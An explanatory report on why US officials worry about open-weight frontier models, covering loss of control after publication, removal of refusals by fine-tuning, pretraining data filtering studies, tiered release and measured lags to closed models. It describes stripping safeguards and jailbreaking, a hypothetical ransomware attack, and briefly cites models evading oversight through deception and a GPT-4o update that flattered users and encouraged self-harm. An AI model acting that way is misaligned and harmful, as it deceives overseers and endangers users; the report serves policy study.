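# Why US national-security concern about frontier AI models centres on open weights and on tracking who trains and deploys them

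## The concern and the terms it uses

Open-weight AI models are models that anyone can download, run and alter. Some US officials, legislators and security researchers consider the publication of the most capable ones a national-security problem, and say the government has no reliable way to find out who trains or uses such models. Two events in June 2026 show the difference that publication makes. On 12 June, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, disabled two of them for every customer after a government directive (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and any enterprise can download it and run it on its own hardware. Anthropic could end all use of its models because customers had access to them only as a service. Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.2,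 because the copies on other people's machines would keep working even if it deleted all of its own.

### Weights, training and degrees of openness

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. During training, the developer's computers process a vast number of examples (trillions of word fragments, for a large language model) and adjust the weights until the outputs approach what the developer wants. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that studied open models for the Biden administration, cautioned that architecture and training data also affect how well a model performs. Someone who only wants to use a finished model generally needs just the weights and a little code to load them.

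Running a model, which engineers call inference, means feeding it inputs while the weights stay fixed. A user can do this on a local machine or on rented cloud computers, though NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, to change its behaviour or add a skill. NTIA gives the example of a group adapting a model to a language missing from the original training text, but the same procedure can also remove a model's refusals. Fine-tuning for either purpose takes much less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expected that gap to widen. A developer who publishes weights therefore gives others the result of the most expensive stage, training from scratch.

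A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface. Every request reaches the operator, which can apply safeguards such as refusals trained into the model, filters on prompts and answers, account checks and monitoring. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get round its protections. It has also banned and reported accounts that used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Users still find wordings that get a closed model to answer requests it should refuse (jailbreaking), and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently prevent every case.

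An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure, according to the definition Microsoft (2026) and dozens of other companies used in a public letter defending such models. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) count a model as fully open-source only if its developers also release the training data and the code, which lets outsiders examine what went into the model or try to build a similar one.

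Officials and reporters often use "open source" more loosely, for models released with weights alone. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gave Meta's Llama 2 as an example of a model with public weights whose licence departed from the standard criteria for open-source software. Some developers release components in stages, or give weights only to vetted researchers. When NTIA asked for public comment in the Federal Register's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), it acknowledged that "openness" had no agreed definition. Most of these distinctions matter little for security, because having the weights is enough to run and alter a model, and an attacker loses almost nothing if the training data stays private.

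Three government bodies come up repeatedly in the debate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, leads US export-control policy, according to CEPA's *Curbing Code*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of Commerce, tests models and has warned about security risks in foreign ones, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. It helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

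### The 2023 definition of a dual-use model

Much of the official vocabulary comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which appeared as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). "Dual-use" is an older term from export control, for technology with both civilian and military applications. The order applied it to AI by defining a "dual-use foundation model" as one that meets all of these conditions:

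- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, a count that corresponds roughly to the number of weights;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or "could be easily modified" to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

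The order then named three dangers as examples. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyber operations against many kinds of target by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. It might also evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The first two dangers involve a person who wants to do harm, and the case against open weights rests mainly on the risk of such misuse. The third concerns the model's own behaviour.

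Because of the phrase about easy modification, the order classed a model as dual-use based on its underlying capability, even if its developer shipped it with safeguards. Paul Scharre's annotations to the order, published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), explain that companies train models to refuse dangerous tasks but that others can train the refusals away, with modifications that may cost only a few hundred dollars. A closed model and an open-weight model of equal ability therefore fell into the same category. The order dealt with openness in a separate section, which described published weights as having substantial benefits for innovation but also substantial security risks, "such as the removal of safeguards within the model". It directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back. The order also imposed a reporting duty on companies developing the largest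 models.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but its approach to classifying models survived. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" and so treats advanced systems as potential dual-use tools that the government should examine early. The newer category is narrower in that officials are to decide which models belong in it through a classified benchmarking process that measures cyber capability, so a model dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would apparently be excluded.

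### The argument in five premises

Advocates of restriction tend to press whichever part of the case is closest to their own work. Put together, the parts make an argument with five premises:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, monitor their use or keep the safeguards in place.
2. Open-weight models reach the capability of the best closed models within months.
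3. That capability gives attackers and weapons-makers real additional help.
4. Governments cannot reliably see who trains such models.
5. Governments cannot reliably see who runs them.

The concern is that open release defeats the usual tools of security policy, because those tools mostly depend on an identifiable party who controls access. An export licence needs an exporter, a sanction needs a supplier who can refuse the customer, and an investigation needs someone to have kept records.

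Premise 1 is the least disputed. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter defending open weights that its organiser posted as NVIDIA's, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

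The claim that open-weight models catch up within months needs fresh evidence every time a new model appears. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, by Rogin and Frankel, reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored 57 on a widely used composite of benchmarks, three points behind the top closed American model. This near-parity makes premise 3 more plausible but doesn't establish it, because general benchmarks do not measure skill at attack.

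Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, risk teams at UK AISI and CAISI now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern, though this falls short of measuring the effect. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, said in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step in a long process. A would-be attacker must still obtain materials, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Her team found it cheap and easy to remove the safeguards from capable open-weight models. She also said that testing the risk from end to end is very hard.

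"Additional" in that premise refers to what policy analysts call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. NTIA defined it by three comparisons. The risk must be greater than that from equivalent closed models, greater than that from other existing technology such as search engines, and must come from future releases, beyond the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. The last comparison can mislead if a regulator applies it one release at a time, because each new model may add only a little risk to the one before while the total grows. NTIA partly addressed this by saying that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. It also admitted that the available evidence made all three comparisons difficult, and that proof of harm might arrive only after the model was public.

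The premise about who trains models differs from the rest, since a government may know just as little about the training of a closed model. It matters here because of premise 1. If control is largely lost at publication, officials have to act beforehand, and for that they need to know who is training what. CSET, writing before NTIA reported, was somewhat optimistic about overseeing developers, because a handful of well-resourced companies had built many of the popular open-weight models and overseeing those few was relatively feasible. It was less optimistic about overseeing who runs the models, because that depends on users being open about what they do, and malicious users will not be. Public platforms such as Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, help observers track many modified versions, but people can also alter and run copies in private.

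Someone could accept all five premises and still think the conclusion too strong. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints, where some party still controls the supply of something others need. The Cato Institute rejects the framing and argues that government restriction currently threatens innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security.

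### Misuse by anyone, and dependence on China

A second concern, about dependence on Chinese models, often accompanies the concern about misuse. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies have begun building products on them. Some legislators fear what Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, called "long-term dependence on adversary-controlled technology" (quoted in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). Americans who rely on Chinese models for ordinary purposes might face hidden flaws, built-in propaganda, data reaching Beijing, or a supplier that cuts them off. The misuse concern is about what any person, anywhere, might do with a capable model, regardless of its developer's nationality.

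Meta's releases raise only the misuse concern. CSET pointed out that adversaries can adapt the models Meta publishes for their own ends, without the resources needed to build such models from scratch. Because Meta is an American company, using its models doesn't make Americans dependent on China. Airbnb's use of Chinese models raises only the dependence concern, because the company isn't using them to attack computer networks or make weapons. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that Airbnb built a customer-service agent with Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap".

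Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks Washington is wrong to conflate concerns about open weights with concerns about Chinese models. He told Rogin and Frankel that the problem with open-source Chinese models is that they are Chinese, however they are released. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has warned that Chinese developers could hand American companies' data to their government. That is a fair objection to a service hosted in China, but a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines need not share data with the developer, a benefit that NTIA credited to open weights. Released weights also cannot be recalled, which troubles people worried about misuse but protects users who depend on a model. Alibaba can withhold the next version of Qwen, but it cannot withdraw a copy that a customer already holds. CNAS (2026) cites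 reporting that China's Commerce Ministry called in three leading developers, including Z.ai and Alibaba, to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their best models, and that one option was to forbid public release. Such a ban would hurt companies that had come to rely on new Chinese releases, and it would slow the spread of capable weights to everyone else, including attackers.

The remedies also differ depending on the concern. A government worried about misuse would want fewer highly capable open-weight releases from any country. In a joint report of November 2026, Garbarino and Moolenaar's committees urged a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, they also recommended a "national American open-weight initiative", with public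 computing power to help build competitive American models whose weights anyone could download.

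## What developers and governments lose when weights are published

The first premise is that once weights are published, nobody can recall them, monitor how people use them, or keep the safeguards in place. The claim about recall is close to plain fact, because people can copy the files. Keeping safeguards in place is an engineering problem, and researchers have been working hard to solve it.

### What an operator controls

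Every request to a closed model passes through the operator's computers, which gives the operator nearly all of its control over the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose authors include staff of UK AISI and Hugging Face, describes what a developer gives up by publishing the weights. The table lists the main controls and what remains of each after publication.

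| What the operator of a closed model can do | What remains after publication |
|---|---|
| Check who a customer is | The developer can ask questions at its own download page, but anyone who has the file can pass it on |
| Log requests and review them | Nothing on a user's own machine; a cloud company that hosts the model may keep records |
| Filter prompts and answers | The developer can publish a filter with the model, and the user can switch it off |
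| Train the model to refuse | The refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove them |
| Ban a user | Only the licence, and the chance of a lawsuit |
| Patch a fault | The developer can publish a better version, and users can keep the old one |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can take down its own copy and ask hosts to do the same; every other copy keeps working |

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and hoped that people would switch. Casper and colleagues count over 3 million downloads of that model a month from Hugging Face.

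A developer that publishes a model's weights can still forbid certain uses in the licence. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that this achieves much. They cite allegations that people adapted Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it. A court can punish a licensee it can find, but a licence can't prevent someone who has the weights from using the model in forbidden ways.

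Governments lose much the same controls, because an order like the one that suspended Fable 5 needs an operator to carry it out. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, so it encourages them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation, and warnings to those who build on the model.

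### One attack under each form of release

A criminal with modest programming skill might want to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom, hoping a model will do the parts he can't.

Someone trying to misuse a closed model first needs an account, perhaps in a false name. Suppose the model refuses his first request, so he disguises his purpose and gets some useful answers, while a filter blocks others. The operator's logs now contain a record of his attempts. If a reviewer or a monitoring program notices them, the operator can ban him, pass what it knows to the police, and block the wording he used for all customers at once. He may still finish before anyone looks, or come back under another name.

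A ransomware attacker can download an open-weight model as capable as a closed one and run it at home. If it refuses his requests, he can switch to a copy that someone else has modified to remove the refusals. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of such copies, often labelled "uncensored". His requests leave no trace outside his own machine. The developer may never hear of the case, and if it does, it can fix the next version but not his copy. Police can still pursue him through the intrusion, the ransom payment, or his computer if they seize it, but they lose one source of early warning, and the developer loses the chance to learn how its safeguards failed.

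If the model is too large for a user's own computer, he may rent access from a cloud company that hosts it. That company has an account for him and perhaps logs, but it did not build the model and may not be looking for misuse. He can also choose among hosts.

### Why refusals do not bind whoever holds the weights

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of dangerous requests and proper refusals, which adjusts its weights until it is likely to refuse such requests. Refusals have no separate mechanism; they depend on the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. Nothing protects those weights from change, so anyone who has them can continue the training with different examples, which will change the weights again and can undo the refusals.

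Refusal training teaches a model to withhold an answer but does little to erase the knowledge behind it, which usually remains. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact, so a little more fine-tuning can revive them.

Researchers have therefore tried unlearning, which alters a finished model to suppress the knowledge itself. Inventors of such methods often report that their models resisted thousands of hostile training examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the same kinds of model, the best defences lasted only around several hundred steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples). Methods that withstood more steps tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

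Training on harmless text can also undo a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and trained them further on encyclopaedia text. The protection quickly stopped working. A firm that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could unintentionally weaken the safeguards and pass the weakened version on.

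People already remove safeguards from open-weight models deliberately and at scale. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. That harm is grave, but it is different from the ones that worry national-security officials.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model cannot reliably forget something, perhaps it should not be trained on it. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers at EleutherAI (which publishes open models), UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tested this idea. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The models differed only in what a filter had removed from their training text.

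The filter used a list of terms typical of research on dangerous biology and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. A strict version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier, in the last phase of training only, to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering added less than one per cent to the computation used in training.

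O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public set of exam questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder form of the test, the models did no better than chance, but their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not drop. To simulate an attack, the team then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

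Casper said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, noting that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms and that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard costs under $100, with a single training run costing about $50. That estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable text to train on and knows how to do the training.

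O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will struggle to obtain the text they need. Assembling truly dangerous material would require expert help and might be harder than renting computers. The question set and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, even though they were deliberately harmless. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much material an attacker needs or how good it has to be.

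A more awkward limit appeared when the team supplied the missing information with the question. It wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer from a particular scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Ordinary search tools routinely give models such passages. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. That is true of a single fact, but less convincing for a long project in which someone must find, compare and apply many sources. Casper and colleagues say nobody has directly tested how a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search tool compares with a knowledgeable one on complex real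 tasks.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering worked better as models grew. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. These figures measure the model's ignorance at release, but not how long that ignorance lasts.

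In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a way to make filtering harder to undo. They filtered out medical documents and then, at regular intervals during training, used some of them to push the model towards worse predictions about medicine. Their model with about one billion parameters needed roughly 2.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.1 million for a model with document filtering alone and 0.23 million for one with Rathi and Radford's finer filtering. The advantage over document filtering grew with size, from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But the one-billion-parameter model had trained on some 20 billion tokens, so an attacker could still restore the missing skill with about a hundredth of one per cent as many tokens.

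The least encouraging result comes from specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, trained models to predict protein sequences without showing them viral proteins. The filtered models became worse at viral-protein tasks and stayed about as good at others, although most of the loss was in one family of viruses. Training on the removed sequences then restored their performance, using at most about $80 of computing time for the largest model. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering explains the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* at all, though their evidence comes from short training runs repeated only three times.

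All of these models are small and none can do anything dangerous, so filtering may work better or worse on a frontier model. It may also never suit some skills. It seems to work well for precise facts that appear in few documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can separate attack from defence in computer security, where both draw on the same knowledge. This matters for US policy because Trump's executive order of June 2026 uses cyber capability to determine which frontier models it covers. Casper and colleagues also note that one filtering scheme proved ineffective when researchers applied it to gpt-oss.

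On present evidence, a developer can make a safeguard that keeps working for a while after the weights are published, if the attacker lacks money, skill or the right data. A state or a competent criminal group could soon get whichever of these it lacked. Filtering training data also depends on the developer's willingness to do it. Several companies say that they filter theirs, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it removed or how well the removal worked.

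### Objections to the premise

Rathi and Radford remark that even the filters around closed models fall to jailbreaks that people find with little effort, and Anthropic's own doubts on this point suggest that the problem will last. Some operators also let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service, and researchers have used such services to tamper with the model's behaviour. Closed release therefore doesn't prevent misuse, but it does let the operator respond, and the operator may fix a jailbreak within days and close the account of the person who used it. EleutherAI's blog post about the *Deep Ignorance* paper makes the related point that refusals and input filters are even plausibly effective only when people reach the model through an interface the developer monitors. An operator that doesn't check its logs and act on them gives up much of its advantage over an open release.

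**Weights can be stolen.** A thief who copies a closed model's weights escapes every control in the table, just as someone who downloads open weights does. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, describes RAND's 2024 scale of five security levels, which range from deterring hobbyists to withstanding the most capable states. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with the second level, and according to the commentary, the top level would cost more than any single company could afford. Neither of the real breaches it cites is a known theft of weights. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and in 2025 a government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI.

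Theft weakens the premise most when the adversary is a capable state. Keeping weights closed may only delay access for China or Russia, and a stolen internal model could be more advanced than any publicly available one. But a state that has stolen a valuable model has good reason to keep it to itself, while publication gives the weights to everyone, including people who could never have stolen them. If a thief does post the weights online, they become open without the developer's consent. The objection therefore supports guarding closed weights more than it supports publishing them.

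**Few people can run the largest models.** CSET observed that many would-be users lack the computing power to run or fine-tune open models at scale, so being able to download a model doesn't guarantee being able to use it. This barrier varies by model. According to Özcan and colleagues, the ten most popular text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 differed in size by a factor of about 400, so they need very different hardware. CSET also warned that open models are often small. The barrier also shrinks with time. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* explains that better training methods let newer, smaller models match older ones with many more parameters. However, anyone who rents a large machine instead of buying one involves a cloud company that might observe how they use it.

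A hub can take down its copy of a model, and removal from a popular site makes the model harder to find, which may be enough to put off a casual user. Casper and colleagues point out that hubs carry hundreds of thousands of models and struggle to reliably identify the ones that break their rules. Some new techniques might help a hub recognise an altered copy under a new name. A developer can build a hidden mark into the weights, and statistical tests can show whether one model descends from another. These methods help trace a model's spread but do not stop anyone from running it. No hub can remove a copy on a private disk, or one that circulates through file-sharing as Mistral's did. The premise should therefore say that nobody can recall *all* the copies, which is the claim that matters for a determined attacker.

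### Staged and tiered release

A developer can't take back published weights, but it can use a staged release. A small group of testers tries the model first, then the wider public uses it through a hosted service, and the developer publishes the weights last. Until then, the developer still has its logs and can withdraw the model. Staging has few drawbacks beyond delay, and it helps the developer find faults that show up in early use. It won't reveal what people discover only once they have the weights and can retrain them, unless the developer tries such retraining beforehand. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying this.

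A tiered system goes further, because some models would never reach the last step. Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on its demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open to all. For a model above an agreed danger threshold, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank admit approved users. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an environment that does not give them the weights. Nobody has yet met the scheme's conditions, which are shared thresholds, tests for specific threats, evaluators independent of the developer, and money to run the vetting and monitoring. Özcan and colleagues accept that the scheme might leave most of the world without access to the most capable models.

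Biosecurity researchers have reached similar positions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents carry out biological tasks, suggests setting access by ability instead of by model. Vetted scientists could keep some sensitive abilities, while developers suppress the ability to evade DNA-order screening for all users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, lists restricted weight release and tiered access among several layers of protection and says no single layer is enough.

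Engineers have also looked for technical compromises between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, so that nobody can run the full model without its permission. That slows every answer, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the withheld layers. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has prepared. Casper and colleagues report that this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, which are thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

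Some prominent AI researchers objected early to the idea of restricting models. CSET's survey of the debate quoted Andrew Ng, who is also an entrepreneur, as saying that licences for large models would "impede open source development and dramatically slow down innovation". He suspected that some of the companies lobbying for licences wanted to avoid open competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the dangers of a few proprietary systems controlling what people read were much greater than any imagined catastrophe from open models. Both objections would apply more strongly to tiers that only the largest companies can afford to satisfy. Restriction also has a downside for safety, since outsiders who can inspect the weights find faults that a developer has missed. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier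 system.

NTIA chose a lighter course and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Because nobody can reverse a release, NTIA proposed watching the leading closed models for warning signs, since open-weight models would probably show similar abilities within months or years. Officials would then see a dangerous capability while an operator could still switch it off, and would have time to decide whether anyone should publish the weights of a model with that capability.

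Any tiered scheme still has two practical weaknesses. First, a single careless or dishonest researcher who has been vetted and given the full weights can leak them to the public. A sandbox avoids this but keeps researchers from the weights they may need to study. Second, a tier binds only the developers who accept it, so one company's restraint protects the public only until another company publishes an equivalent model. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of its eventual release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

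## How soon open-weight models match the closed frontier

The second premise is that open-weight models match the best closed models within months. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag at three to eight months, so the premise is broadly right about general ability. It is harder to confirm for hacking, because closed models advanced suddenly in April 2026 and there is little evidence on how fast open-weight models are following.

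### What a lag measures

Evaluators usually measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model, finding the latest closed model that it equals, and counting the months between their release dates. This gives the age of the capability that anyone can now download. Officials would rather know how long it will be before somebody releases an open-weight model that equals today's best closed model, which may take more or less time than the past lag.

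A match on a single test is weak evidence that an open-weight model has caught up with closed ones. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep of how well AI tools find one type of programming flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37 and 28. SecureWorld's *Alert* went further, reporting that GLM-5.2 was as good at finding bugs as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model with unusual skill at hacking. But it advised scepticism about the exact percentages, partly because outside researchers could not always get access to Mythos Preview. A model that finds flaws well may also be poor at turning them into attacks.

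Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, which is less easily skewed by a single test. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which no model was significantly ahead of it. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months and about 7 points.

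The estimated lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on resampled scores and generously counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it was released. But each score is uncertain by several points, so under the generous rule the two models might count as level. The lag also grows until a better open-weight model is released. Without one, the strict figure would have passed six months by 28 May.

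President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as CAISI noted in an earlier report on DeepSeek. CAISI evaluates one model at a time and places it on a timeline of earlier models. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any difference to a number between 0 and 1. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

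CAISI (2026) applied this to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in a report of 1 May. V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of completing a task were about 14 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance. The closed model nearest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

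### The estimates side by side

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), finished in July, said the model was released on 16 June and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capability. CAISI did not calculate the lags, but the release dates put them at about six and four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) presents a hobbyist tracker built from a commercial index, on which GLM-5.2 equalled the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored nine points higher.

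UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, tested only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, some suited to a technically trained novice and a few to someone with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and V4 Pro about as well as one from five months before. On longer simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 it had measured privately for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. That range slightly understates V4 Pro's lag, because in the simulated attacks it did worse than a closed model seven months older, which was not itself the best of its time.

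The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their report, first published on 23 July, found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models, and gave no lag in months (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Their aggregate cyber estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain than those for other models because it came from a single benchmark. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index and was 6 to 7 months behind.

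| Evaluator and date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks in five fields, some of them private | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | The best available on each day | General index | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 | Commercial general index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks in several fields | About 6 months, from release dates |
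| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | Exploit writing and one simulated attack | No figure |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Officials have publicly given similar ranges. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports Andrew Strait of UK AISI as saying in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the gap at four to eight months, using data from outside the institute.

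### Why the figures differ

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as capable as closed models that were two months old, while CAISI found it about eight months behind. The choice of tests is probably the main reason for the difference, and both could have reported honestly. On a well-known set of graduate science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

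Public tests favour open-weight models more generally. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Epoch AI suspects that the developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for the public tests. The LessWrong analysis notes that poor hosting may also lower scores on private tests, which are often run through outside hosting companies. Poor hosting can't explain much of CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented machines and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

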